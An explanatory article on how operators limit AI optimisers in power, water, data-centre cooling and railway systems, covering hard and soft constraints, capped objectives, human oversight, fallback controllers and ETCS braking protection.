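# Limits on AI that optimises critical infrastructure: hard constraints, bounded objectives and human oversight

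## What it means to optimise a public system, and the three kinds of limit

Utilities and transport operators run their networks by choosing settings, such as which pumps to run, how long a traffic light stays green and how much power each station generates. Optimising a network means choosing the settings that minimise some measured quantity, usually cost, energy use or delay. Engineers have used computers for this for decades. More recently, some of these programs have begun to learn from data which settings to choose, and in some places they control the equipment directly, with no person in between. Power, water and transport count as critical infrastructure because homes, hospitals and businesses cannot function for long without them. It therefore matters which limits operators build into these programs and who decides those limits.

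### The parts of an optimiser

An optimiser is a program, learned or not, that searches for the settings that make a stated quantity, called the objective, as large or as small as possible. It also needs a model, which predicts what each choice of settings would do, and constraints, which rule some choices out. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025) describes power grid optimisation in much the same way, as finding the best actions for lower cost, lower losses or better reliability under constraints.

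*WaterAdmin* (2026), a paper on running community water systems with AI agents, gives a compact formal example of optimisation. At each time step *t*, the optimiser picks an action xₜ, which sets the state of the pumps and other equipment. The energy cost is eₜ × E(xₜ), the price of electricity at that moment times the energy the action uses. Every point in the network has a minimum pressure, so that customers get their water, and a maximum, for safety. The optimiser looks for the cheapest series of actions that meets demand and keeps the pressure at every point within its limits.

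Those pressures are examples of operating limits, which set the range of temperatures, flows, speeds, voltages or loadings within which a system may run. Operators usually stay some way inside that range, and the distance they keep between normal operation and the point of failure is the safety margin.

The model needs as much scrutiny as the objective. No model of a pipe network is exact, and a search through thousands of schedules will tend to favour those whose cost or risk the model underestimates, because the error improves their scores.

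### Fixed rules and learned controllers

A fixed rule might read "start the second pump when the tank falls below three metres". An engineer can read it, test it at 2.9 and 3.1 metres, and know what it will do next year. But the rule doesn't account for anything its author left out, such as the price of electricity or tomorrow's heat.

A learned controller gets its behaviour from past data. K-water, South Korea's state water company, uses one to dose the chemicals that make dirt clump together and settle. Shin (2025), in *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant*, explains that an operator used to run a laboratory test, compare the result with a reference table and set the dose by judgement, which took more than 30 minutes when the river changed suddenly. The new system sorts the incoming water into one of ten types by its temperature, acidity, cloudiness and conductivity, predicts the right dose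 with a statistical model and applies it. The system can respond to combinations that no reference table covers, but nobody wrote down the rule that links those measurements to the dose, so an engineer cannot check it by reading it. The system's accuracy may also decay as conditions in the plant or the river move away from those in the training data. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other security agencies, lists this "model drift" among the risks to safety and availability.

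Which part of an optimiser is learned affects whether its constraints are enforced. If a learned model only forecasts demand, a conventional solver can still search for a schedule and enforce every constraint. A bad forecast then leads to a poor schedule, but one that satisfies the constraints as the solver calculates them. If a learned controller outputs actions directly, there may be no solver to enforce the constraints. Stewart and colleagues mention a hybrid remedy for the grid, in which a neural network proposes an action and a physics-based check verifies it. Such a check is a shield if it examines every proposed action and replaces those it predicts to be unsafe.

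### Three kinds of limit

Operators can limit an optimiser in three broad ways. A hard constraint is a condition that every chosen action must meet, however large the gain from breaking it. A bounded objective has caps, floors or weights that stop the optimiser from pursuing one quantity without end. Human oversight means that people approve the optimiser's actions, or watch them and can step in.

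Suppose a water utility uses an optimiser to schedule its pumps and reduce its electricity bill. Electricity is most expensive in the early evening, and the optimiser finds a schedule that rests one pump during those hours. This saves 80 euros compared with the usual schedule but leaves a district on a hill with pressure below the limit for an hour. If the utility has set the penalty for an hour of low pressure at 50 euros, the schedule still comes out 30 euros ahead, so the optimiser chooses it. The pressure limit is a soft constraint, meaning that breaching it incurs a penalty that a large enough gain can outweigh. Raising the penalty to 100 euros would prevent this breach, but not one on an evening when a price spike raised the saving to 120 euros.

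With a hard constraint, the utility forbids the schedule outright. It forgoes the 80 euros, and would do so even if prices spiked. But if a main bursts and water escapes faster than the pumps can replace it, every possible schedule leaves some district below the minimum. A solver that respects the constraint then returns no schedule, just when one is most needed.

The utility therefore needs a fallback, the simpler automatic or manual control that takes over when the AI is switched off or fails. This might be the old rule based on the tank's level, or an operator who closes valves around the break and decides which district goes short. It could also be a second calculation that drops the electricity bill from the objective and finds the schedule with the smallest shortfall. This uses the one real advantage of a soft constraint, that it always leaves the optimiser with an answer. With any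 of these fallbacks, someone has to decide beforehand whether to prioritise water for the hospital or for the hill.

Demand is uncertain too, and a utility that wanted pressure to hold under every conceivable demand might never find an affordable schedule. Engineers often use a chance constraint instead, which is a condition that must hold with at least a stated probability. Before anyone agrees to that probability, they need to know what it allows in practice. If pressure on the hill must hold with 99% probability in each hour, it can still be low for up to 88 hours a year on average. The constraint also doesn't limit how far the pressure may fall in those hours.

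Now suppose the utility bounds the objective by counting at most 40 euros of savings on any one evening. The risky schedule then scores 40 − 50 = −10, and the usual schedule scores higher. One drawback is that a harmless schedule that saved 80 euros would score no better than one that saved 40. Another is that the cap protects the hill only while the penalty is larger than the cap. But the cap removes the reward for extreme schedules, including those whose harm nobody thought to write into a constraint.

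Human oversight could catch the same schedule if the operator can see on screen what will happen on the hill. A human in the loop must approve each action, while a human on the loop watches and can intervene. Which of these is possible may depend on how fast the system runs. Shin reports that the K-water models run a new analysis every one to five minutes. That is 288 to 1,440 rounds a day for each process, and no operator can weigh that many proposals one by one.

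A utility may also install a protection layer, a separate system that can block or override the optimiser and does not share its objective. In the example, it could be a pressure switch on the hill that starts a standby pump whenever the pressure drops too low, regardless of the schedule or the price of electricity. The switch enforces a hard limit without relying on the optimiser's model or code, although it does need a working standby pump.

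### What a measured objective leaves out

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government uses them for control. People now use "Goodhart's law" to mean that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A program's objective has to be something it can calculate, which covers only part of what people want from a water supply. The electricity bill omits the wear on a motor that starts twelve times a night, and the hours that water sits in a tank losing its chlorine. The utility measures pressure only where it has sensors, so a schedule can keep every sensor above the minimum while the pressure drops too low in a street between two of them. Under the old schedule, the sensor readings may have been a fair guide to the pressure in that street. They become a less reliable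 guide when a program searches for the cheapest schedule that keeps them above the minimum, because even a program that works correctly will favour schedules that save money by lowering pressure where there are no sensors.

An optimiser can also cut too much spare capacity, for a related reason. A standby pump, a full tank and a little extra pressure all cost money every day but are useful on the rare day when something breaks. If the model contains no such day, spare capacity only adds cost, and the optimiser will remove as much of it as the constraints allow. Historical data may not help much. K-water trained its models on one to three years of operating records, according to Shin. If a failure happens once in ten years on average, there is about a 74% chance that three years of records contain no example.

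K-water controls its pumps, Shin writes, to the minimum pressure that the pipes to its reservoirs require. This saves electricity, but surplus pressure would help to cover a burst, a large fire or a wrong forecast. Whether running at the minimum is prudent depends on whether the engineers included a reserve for such events when they set it. If they did, the optimiser will preserve the reserve. If they counted only ordinary demand, it will run the system with no margin and report a saving. The margin has to be included as a constraint or as a term in the objective, because an optimiser that only minimises the electricity bill will not preserve it.

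### Operational technology and its layers

Operational technology (OT) is the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. Office computing handles information, so a fault there might produce wrong bills, but a fault in OT can flood a street or poison a water supply. Engineers commonly use the Purdue model to divide OT and office systems into levels. CISA uses the model to sort the places where AI might go, and the table below adds what each level would hold in the pump example.

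| Level | What it contains | In the pump example | AI uses that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, and actuators that move things | Pressure gauges, pump motors, valves | Source of data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | Small industrial computers that regulate one process | The controller that starts and stops a pump | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state |
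| 2: local supervision | Control software and operators' screens for one process or line | The screen with pressures and alarms | Early signs of equipment trouble, with an alert to the operator |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Systems that oversee a whole site and store its records | The program that plans the day's pumping | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Ordinary corporate computing | Electricity contracts, customers' bills | Language models and agents for office work, analysis of exported data |

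In this scheme predictive models mostly belong at levels 0 to 3, and large language models, the technology behind chatbots, at levels 4 and 5. Most of the listed uses detect, forecast or recommend. An optimiser that controls equipment must also send its output back down the levels. A program at level 3 computes a setting and sends it to a controller at level 1, which moves a valve at level 0. CISA encourages operators to push data out of the OT network to the AI, so that the AI has no standing access to the network. This works for an AI that only gives advice, but one that sets valves every few minutes needs a path back into the network, which an intruder or a faulty program could also use.

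Limits can also be placed at any of these levels. A cap on the objective is part of the optimiser. A pressure switch wired to a pump works at levels 0 and 1, and keeps working when all the systems above it have crashed.

### Where AI advises and where it controls in 2026

An AI can be used in an advisory role, where a person carries out its suggestions, or in closed-loop control, where its actions take effect directly. The limits a system needs depend heavily on which of these it uses, but reports of AI "running" a network often don't distinguish between the two.

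Electricity companies mostly use AI for advice. Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that American utilities use it to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first. Uneven results and outputs that nobody can audit hold back wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not work out afterwards what an AI system had read, what it had done, or why. The US energy department is nevertheless funding AI for grid operations and real-time support of operators, Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*.

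California's grid operator, CAISO, uses AI for more than forecasting. Power stations and line owners ask it for permission to take equipment out of service, and its staff must check that the grid can cope without it. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* reports that a set of AI agents now analyses more than 500 of these requests for the next day in under eight minutes each night, before the reviewers start work. The reviewers see the evidence and make the final decision. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, the company that sells the system, so the praise deserves some scepticism, but there is independent evidence of CAISO's caution. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* found that staff were testing each of four agents separately in July 2025, five months before the pilot was due to be ready.

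The European transmission company TenneT has a tool called GridOptions in its control room. It checks for overloaded lines up to 24 hours ahead and offers operators several plans for relieving them, with the advantages and drawbacks of each. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, distinguish AI-assisted human control, joint decision-making and full AI control, and place GridOptions in the first category. They would consider giving it more autonomy only after it has proved reliable, robust and explainable. They also note that human operators in air traffic management are still ultimately responsible for safety.

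Closed-loop control is easier to find on roads and in waterworks. An AI system in Beijing's Haidian district sets the traffic lights at 19 junctions, according to Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026). Conventional lights there follow one timetable around the clock. The AI system can produce about 200 timing plans within 50 seconds, and it extends green lights by 1 to 15 seconds when traffic builds up. The newspaper reports that average speeds rose by about 21% and a congestion index fell by about 19% at 13 of the junctions. It does not compare them with junctions that kept their old timing, so some of the change may have other causes.

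Stewart and colleagues write that grid operators still approach full automation cautiously. Their leading example of a closed loop combines advisory use with closed-loop control. Entergy Louisiana, an American utility, uses smart-meter data to predict which transformers are about to fail so that crews can replace them in time, which is advisory use. The system also reroutes power and isolates faults automatically, which is closed-loop control. Stewart and colleagues credit this automatic part with the 536 outages the system has reportedly prevented. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, expect people to have fewer opportunities to intervene as AI displaces human labour.

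K-water has probably taken closed-loop control furthest among these cases. Shin describes autonomous control of all eight stages of water treatment, from the intake valves to the dose of ozone, and a programme that covers 43 plants. The savings are modest and vary by source. K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant* puts the cut in electricity costs at more than 5%. Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, a case study by the body that certified the first of the plants, puts the fall in power consumption there at 10%. Even here, it is unclear whether the AI controls the pumps or only advises operators. K-water describes an AI that turns pumps on and off, but on the same page it describes an energy management system that "suggests" plans for the equipment that uses the most power, which would include the pumps. The difference determines whether an operator has a chance to reject a bad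 schedule before the pressure drops.

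## Cooling plants run by AI: limits drawn by the operators

Google's data centres show more clearly than K-water's plants how an operator moves an AI from advice to control. A data centre is a building full of servers, which turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. Large refrigeration machines called chillers cool the water that carries this heat away, and cooling towers outside release the heat into the air. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) puts cooling at about 30–40% of a typical data centre's energy use. The operator's objective is to reduce that share, and the most important limit is that the servers must not overheat.

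### From advice to control at Google

Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind began with an advisory system. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, describe training neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors. One group of networks predicted the site's power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total energy use divided by that of its computers. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so the system could check its recommendations against the operating limits.

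In a live test, cooling energy fell by 40%. This reduced the PUE overhead, the part of the ratio above 1, by 15%, which would lower a PUE of 1.10 to 1.085. The published evidence was a graph of one typical day, on which PUE dropped when the recommendations were switched on and rose again when they were switched off. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that other researchers criticised the claim in 2018 for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

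By August 2018 the AI was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, explain that the operators had asked for similar savings without having to carry out the AI's recommendations by hand. They had learned some useful practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load across more equipment, but implementing them took too much effort and supervision. The manual step had also been a safeguard, because no recommendation took effect until a person acted on it. With direct control, the engineers had to find other ways to stop a bad action.

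### The control cycle and its eight safeguards

Every five minutes, the cloud-based AI reads the plant's sensors. Its neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The AI picks the actions that should use the least energy while meeting the safety constraints, and sends them to the data centre. The local control system checks them before carrying them out.

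Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms around this cycle:

1. The AI estimates its confidence in every possible action and discards those in which it has little confidence.
2. Two layers of checks examine the chosen actions. The first compares them with a list of safety constraints that the operators wrote, and the second, in the local control system, applies that system's own constraints.
3. The cloud program and the plant communicate constantly. Without this, a plant that lost its connection might go on following old instructions.
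4. The system monitors continuously whether AI control is breaking a safety constraint.
5. If it is, control passes automatically to a neutral state.
6. The handover is smooth, to avoid sudden changes to the equipment.
7. The rules that conventional automation uses remain in place as a fallback.
8. Operators can override the AI at any time, and their commands take precedence over its actions.

These safeguards differ in how much they depend on the AI. The confidence estimate comes from the same program that proposes the actions, so an error in that program could affect both. The local check is a protection layer because it can block an action however large the predicted saving, although railways separate protection from optimisation much further. Monitoring and automatic handover limit how long a breach lasts but don't prevent it. The override helps only if someone notices the problem in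 time. Gamble and Gao give no figures for how often operators used the override or the system handed over control by itself.

Gamble and Gao report that, at launch, the AI used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than the plants had used in the past, and that the improvement had reached about 30% nine months later. They attribute the gain to the training data, which grew over roughly the same period from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million. But the comparison is with the plants' own history, so changes in equipment or server load may explain part of the improvement.

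Gamble and Gao write that Google also deliberately confined the AI to a narrower operating range than it could have used, accepting a smaller energy saving to reduce risk. They don't estimate how much more energy a wider range would have saved, but they expected to widen it as the technology matured. Google made this trade-off alone, and it would both keep any extra saving and be the first to bear the losses from an overheated server room.

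### How the 2022 method filters actions

The 2018 account leaves out most of the technical detail. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) provides it for a later system, which DeepMind and Google tested with Trane, a provider of building control systems. The test sites were a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from the results of its actions which ones earn the most reward, and here the reward was low energy use. Luo and colleagues describe their core algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) does not count the data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning.

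At both sites, a rule-based controller normally decided which machines to run and at what settings. The AI took over those decisions. Each of its actions was a combination of twelve settings, such as the temperature of the water leaving each chiller, the flow through the pumps and the number of cooling towers in use. Every five minutes it went through the following steps:

1. It generated about 100,000 candidate actions, all of them within the limits that the building's managers had placed on the settings.
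2. Ten neural networks predicted the results of each candidate over the next 15 minutes. They predicted energy use and 24 other quantities that had limits of their own, such as water temperature.
3. The program discarded every candidate that seemed likely to break one of those 24 limits.
4. It usually chose the remaining candidate with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of cases it tried a promising but less certain candidate instead, to learn more about the plant.

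The ten networks have the same design but start from different random values and see the training data in a different order. Together they are an ensemble, and the amount by which their predictions differ serves as a measure of uncertainty. A candidate passes step 3 if

μ + α × σ ≤ u

where μ is the average of the ten predictions, σ is their standard deviation (a measure of how widely they spread), u is the limit, and α is a multiplier that sets how cautious the test is. Luo and colleagues set α to 1.

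Suppose the chilled water must not rise above 45°F (7.2°C) in the next 15 minutes, and the program is comparing three candidates. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Candidate | Predictions of the ten networks | Average (μ) | Spread (σ) | μ + σ | Result | Energy score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Five at 43.9°F, five at 44.9°F | 44.4 | 0.5 | 44.9 | Kept | 510 |
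| B | Five at 43.2°F, five at 45.2°F | 44.2 | 1.0 | 45.2 | Discarded | 490 |
| C | Five at 44.7°F, five at 44.9°F | 44.8 | 0.1 | 44.9 | Kept | 500 |

B has the lowest average temperature and the best energy score, but the program discards it because the networks' predictions for it differ too much. It then chooses C over A to save energy. With a multiplier of 2, A would come out at 45.4°F and fail, while C would be exactly at the limit of 45.0°F. With a multiplier of 3, C would fail too, and no action would be left. The multiplier therefore determines how much energy saving the operator gives up for caution and how often the AI has no action to propose.

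The spread used in the test measures only how far the ten networks disagree. Luo and colleagues attach no probability to it, so the test is not a chance constraint. If the true temperature followed a bell curve with the predicted average and spread, an action that only just passed would break the limit about 16% of the time, but the spread may not reflect how uncertain the temperature is. The networks may agree closely on an action's average effect even though its actual effect varies with the weather. They may also agree because they all learned the same mistake from the same data.

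### Limits on settings and limits on outcomes

Luo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of constraint. An action constraint applies to the commands the AI sends to the equipment, for example "never set this chiller above 42°F". The program can guarantee that its commands meet such a constraint, because it can check each one before sending it. An observation constraint applies to the sensor readings that follow, for example "the supply water must stay at or below 45°F". Those readings depend on the weather, how many people are in the building, the condition of the machines and the effects of earlier actions. The filter in step 3 will keep them within the limit only if the prediction model is accurate.

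Most limits that matter to the public are limits on outcomes. In the earlier water utility example, residents on the hill care about pump settings only because these affect the pressure in their taps. An operator can replace an outcome limit with stricter limits on settings, allowing only those that have proved safe in all the conditions seen so far. This relies less on the model's predictions, but it rules out many settings that would have been harmless and cheaper.

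The team considered both standard ways to write the outcome limits. Soft constraints needed specific penalties, which were very hard to get from the people who ran the buildings. A hard constraint on future readings was impossible to guarantee. The team chose a filter that would respect the limits if the model was correct, and adjusted it by hand when it fell short. This compromise was acceptable because small breaches were tolerable in these buildings.

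The model was badly wrong at first because its training data came from the old rule-based controller, which had kept many settings the same throughout. The networks learned to predict the plant's behaviour from the weather and the load, and their predictions often did not depend on the settings at all. They still scored well on past data, where the settings hardly changed, but they were useless for choosing settings, because they predicted the same temperature whatever value the AI chose. Disagreement between the networks was not a reliable sign of the fault, since they all had the same gap in their data.

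The engineers found the problem by testing the model against facts they already knew. For example, running two chillers takes more energy than running one at a low load, but less at a high load. They wrote a few dozen tests of this kind and used the combined score to decide whether a new model was fit to deploy. They also reduced the number of sensor readings the model used and stopped training it on the old controller's records, even though these outnumbered the AI's own by about ten to one.

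Faulty sensors are another problem for outcome limits. In one case, the sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the main sensor on the supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F. The AI learned that it could set the chiller to 47°F and still get 45°F on the main sensor. Luo and colleagues present this as an improvement, which it was if the main sensor was accurate. If the chiller's sensor was the accurate one, the water was 2°F too warm even though the main sensor showed 45°F.

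### Manual adjustments

The building managers had never had to write down all their limits before. They could judge whether a particular situation was acceptable, but listing every unacceptable situation in advance was much harder. After long discussions with them and with Trane, the team arrived at 59 constraints on actions and 24 on observations. Some were complicated, such as a temperature limit defined by nested minimums and maximums over six other quantities, some of which the managers could change.

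The constraints sometimes contradicted each other, leaving the AI with no permitted action. The engineers then had to trace the conflict and work out with Trane which limits were necessary. They also regularly compared the AI's choices with the old controller's. Several times, the old controller had done things that the AI's constraints forbade, so they relaxed those constraints. They also changed some outcome limits that were so tight that both controllers broke them. The old controller's behaviour gave some evidence that the original limits were stricter than the building needed, although loosening a limit because a program cannot meet it would normally be a warning sign.

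The networks were unsuitable for deciding how many chillers to run because they predicted only 15 minutes ahead. To avoid wear, a chiller could switch on or off at most once every two hours, so the AI should turn one off only if the others could provide enough cooling for that long. The engineers therefore wrote rules for the number of chillers, using their knowledge of the plant and its past data, and left the other settings to the AI. They also had to correct the sensor data, because some sensors were stuck on one value and others reported in different units from the limits that applied to them.

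The fallback was the old controller. It took over automatically if the AI broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount or failed to produce an action. The engineers or Trane could also switch the AI off whenever its recommendations worried them. Returning control to the AI always required a person at Trane to flip a switch.

### What the building tests measured

Energy use in a building depends heavily on the weather, so comparing one month with the next would be unreliable. Instead, the team alternated daily between the AI and the old controller for about three months at each site. They left out the first two hours after every handover, because the previous controller's decisions still affected the plant, and compared only hours with a similar outdoor temperature and cooling load.

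The AI used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. It met the outcome limits most of the time, about as often as the old controller did. This is better evidence than Google's comparison with its own past, although the savings are smaller. The AI might save more elsewhere, since engineers had tuned the old controllers before the tests began. Rawat counts the results as two live experiments rather than a broad and lasting rollout.

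The savings were smallest when the weather was hot and the load was high. Luo and colleagues suggest that the equipment was then running close to its maximum capacity, which left the AI with fewer useful choices. An operator who returned control to the old rules on the hottest afternoons, when a plant has the least spare capacity, would therefore lose the AI's savings when they are smallest in percentage terms.

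### What operators have tested and installed since

These experiments are several years old, but the industry still refers to them. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) calls Google's 2016 figure the best-known benchmark. It reports that data centres increasingly use AI to optimise cooling, and that the savings they quote are often in double digits but not always comparable.

The most detailed recent evidence comes from China, where Zhan and colleagues ran a learned controller in two server rooms of a large commercial data centre during 2024. The controller set the fan speeds and water valves of the air-cooling units. They report over 2,000 hours of operation, savings of 14–21% and no breach of the safety limits. The operator decided how many units the AI could control, starting with 4 of the 11 in a room, then allowing 6 once the results were good, and eventually all of them.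 Limiting the number of units caps the damage a bad decision can do, whether or not the AI's model is right.

Unlike the 2022 system, this controller treats temperature as a soft constraint during training. Each sensor in the aisles that supply cold air to the servers adds a penalty of ln(1 + exp(T − ρ)), multiplied by a fixed weight, where T is the temperature and ρ the limit. With a limit of 25°C, the penalty before weighting is about 0.05 at 22°C, 0.69 at 25°C and 3.05 at 28°C. The penalty starts to rise before the temperature reaches the limit, so training favours keeping a margin, but a large enough energy saving could still outweigh the penalty. On a small test rig with a limit of 22°C, the controller stayed within the limit, while two other learning methods exceeded it to reduce energy use.

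The clean record is encouraging but short. If breaches occurred at random about once a month, there would be roughly a 6% chance of seeing none in 2,000 hours. Conventional controllers were also running most of the units in the room for part of that time. The saving counts only the electricity used by the air-cooling units, not by the chillers that supply them with cold water. The AI tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly wider, which may have shifted a little of the work to the chillers.

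Few other studies test their methods in a real plant. In *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026) found that, of 28 studies of data-centre control, 18 had tested their methods only in simulation and 5 had reached physical hardware or a working facility. None of the 28 counted the water that cooling consumes. The reviewers classified the studies from their abstracts, so they may have missed some details. Still, the omission of water shows how an objective can be incomplete, because many cooling towers work by evaporating water and minimising electricity alone does not limit how much they use.

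Some operators still prefer AI that only advises. Salivio (2026), in *Phaidra partners Aligned on AI data centre operations*, reports that Aligned, a data-centre company, is installing read-only AI agents across its sites. The agents analyse data from the cooling and power systems, look for early signs of trouble and answer operators' questions. Others are working towards AI that controls the cooling. NTT Data and the air-conditioning manufacturer Daikin planned to start a trial in July 2026 of a system that predicts the heat of the servers and adjusts the cooling to match, according to Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres*. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) argues that operators of very large scientific computers would be reluctant to trust an opaque optimiser, and recommends explicit safety checks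 and cautious estimates of savings.

### How far a private plant resembles a public system

A cooling plant is technically similar to a waterworks. Both have pumps, valves, sensors that drift and demand that changes with the weather, and both usually have an older controller that can serve as a fallback. The cooling plant is the easier case in some respects. Luo and colleagues note that demand in a Google data centre is fairly stable, whereas demand in a commercial building can change quickly with the number of people inside. Both of their sites could also return to the old controller every other day, which kept the fallback in regular use. A city that relied on its AI for years might discover only in an emergency that the old controller's rules no longer suited the water network.

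The greater difference is who bears the risk. Google owned the data centres, paid for the electricity and would have suffered first from a failure, so it had good reason to weigh the saving against the danger. A water utility that runs its pumps closer to the limit keeps the saving, while its customers risk low pressure and usually can't choose another supplier. The second of the 2022 test sites had some of this problem, because its managers set the comfort limits but other people lived in the flats and attended the clinic.

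A private plant can also become a public concern when enough people depend on it. In November 2025, a cooling failure at a data centre near Chicago stopped trading on the markets of CME Group, a large derivatives exchange, for more than ten hours. Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025) reports that staff and contractors had not followed the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather. The owner, CyrusOne, blamed human error, and the reports do not mention AI. CME had a backup site near New York but chose not to use it because it expected a short outage, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The failure disrupted markets from Tokyo to London, where traders had no say in how CyrusOne ran the cooling towers or when CME would switch to its backup.

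## Railways: a protection system separate from the optimiser

Railway passengers, like a water utility's customers, bear the risk of decisions that somebody else makes. Railways reduce that risk by keeping the equipment that prevents collisions separate from the people and programs that decide how to run the trains.

Two systems provide most of the protection. An interlocking controls the signals and movable rails at a junction, and rejects any route that conflicts with one already in use. Automatic train protection (ATP) enforces speed limits and stopping points, and brakes the train if the driver does not. Separate systems are used to improve punctuality and reduce running costs. Dispatching software sets the order in which trains go, and automatic train operation (ATO) controls how a train accelerates and brakes.

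European railways are replacing their national automatic train protection systems with the common European Train Control System (ETCS). The ERTMS Users Group's *Automatic Train Operation* explains that ETCS supervises a train's movement for safety, while automatic train operation (ATO) drives the train, tries to keep to the timetable and saves energy where possible. The European Union's railway agency states in its requirements that ATO "is not a safety critical system" and assigns any safety requirement to another system, such as ETCS (ERA, 2024). Engineers can therefore change what ATO optimises without changing the braking limits.

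### How ETCS supervises a train

A train under ETCS needs a movement authority, permission to travel as far as a stated point. Trackside equipment issues it once the interlocking has locked the route and the track ahead is clear. When the train in front leaves a section of track, the following train receives a new authority that includes that section.

ERA's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020) describes how the on-board computer works backwards from the stopping point to find, for each position, the highest speed at which the emergency brake could still stop the train in time, given the slope of the track. The computer adds distance for the time the brakes take to reach full force and for errors in the measured speed, assuming the worst case for both. This gives the last point at which an emergency brake command would still work, and ETCS overrides the driver if the train reaches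 it.

The driver gets several chances to brake before the emergency brake applies. A signal on the cab display prompts the driver to start braking, and nine seconds later the permitted speed begins to fall. If the train goes too fast, a warning sounds, and the driver has about four seconds after exceeding the permitted speed to slow down before the emergency brake applies. Some trains apply the ordinary brakes automatically before that, because frequent emergency stops can damage the train and the track.

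In ERA's example, a train travelling at 300 km/h on a slight downhill slope needs 7,513 metres between the first indication and the stopping point. The driver's thirteen seconds account for about 1,080 of those metres.

### The stopping distance and what caution costs

A train's stopping distance is

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is its speed, t is the delay before the brakes take effect, and a is the assured braking, the deceleration that the railway is willing to rely on. Suppose a train travels at 40 m/s (144 km/h) with a delay of 5 seconds. The table compares two assumptions about its brakes. The last two columns also assume that trains are 200 metres long and that the line has sections of 1,000 metres, each of which must be clear before the next train may enter.

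| Assured braking | Distance during the delay | Braking distance | Stopping distance | Shortest time between trains | Trains per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 m/s² | 200 m | 1,143 m | 1,343 m | 64 s | 57 |
| 0.5 m/s² | 200 m | 1,600 m | 1,800 m | 75 s | 48 |

The more cautious assumption adds about 460 metres to the stopping distance and reduces the line's theoretical capacity by 15%. Real lines carry fewer trains than the theoretical maximum because timetables need slack, but the trade-off is the same. The railway could keep the shorter distance by reducing the speed to about 123 km/h, but journeys would take longer. If it assumed 0.7 m/s² and the brakes delivered only 0.5, a train that braked at the last moment would pass its stopping point at about 77 km/h.

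Under ETCS, two organisations jointly determine what braking performance to assume. The train operator supplies the nominal performance of the brakes and two correction factors, one for variation on dry rails and one for the loss of grip on wet rails. In ERA's high-speed example these are about 0.8 and 0.89, so brakes that nominally deliver 1 m/s² are assumed to deliver about 0.71 m/s². The infrastructure manager, which runs the track, decides how certain the dry-rail figure must be and how much of the wet-rail correction to apply. For the train in the table, dropping the wet-rail correction would shorten the calculated stopping distance by roughly 120 metres.

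The dry-rail figure is a chance constraint. In the high-speed example, the infrastructure manager requires a 99.9999999% probability that an emergency stop achieves at least the assumed deceleration. For wet rails, where braking is still extremely difficult to model, ERA relies on standard field tests instead of such a probability.

Trains whose carriages change from day to day get a cruder calculation, based on a single braking figure that the driver or another member of staff enters. For the same three-coach train at 160 km/h, this method gives a total distance of 2,464 metres instead of 2,107. The infrastructure manager adjusts the result with general correction factors, and nobody has quantified how reliable it is. The railways have not been able to agree on default values for those factors.

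The assumptions can also be stricter than safety requires. Engineers working on ATO at AŽD, a Czech signalling company, asked whether ETCS would intervene on a train that was already braking gently and would stop 30 metres short of its target. According to AŽD's *ETCS Braking curves*, it could, because two assumptions in the calculation are unnecessarily restrictive. Marek and Bartholomeus (2024) describe changes that bring the curves closer to how trains actually brake. Some were already in the EU's 2023 specifications, and others were formal change requests.

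### The general design: Simplex and runtime assurance

Control engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. It has a complex controller that performs well but nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a switch between them. Runtime assurance is the broader name for methods that check a controller while it is running. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares Simplex to a driving instructor's car, with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. On the railway, the driver or the ATO is the complex controller, the emergency brake serves as the simple one, and ETCS is the switch.

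The switch has to act well before the train breaks a safety rule. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states, which break no safety rule, from recoverable ones, from which the simple controller can keep the system safe. A train travelling at 40 m/s, 1,000 metres from its stopping point, has broken no rule, but braking at 0.7 m/s² can no longer stop it in time. Its state is admissible but not recoverable, so the switch should have acted at least 343 metres earlier.

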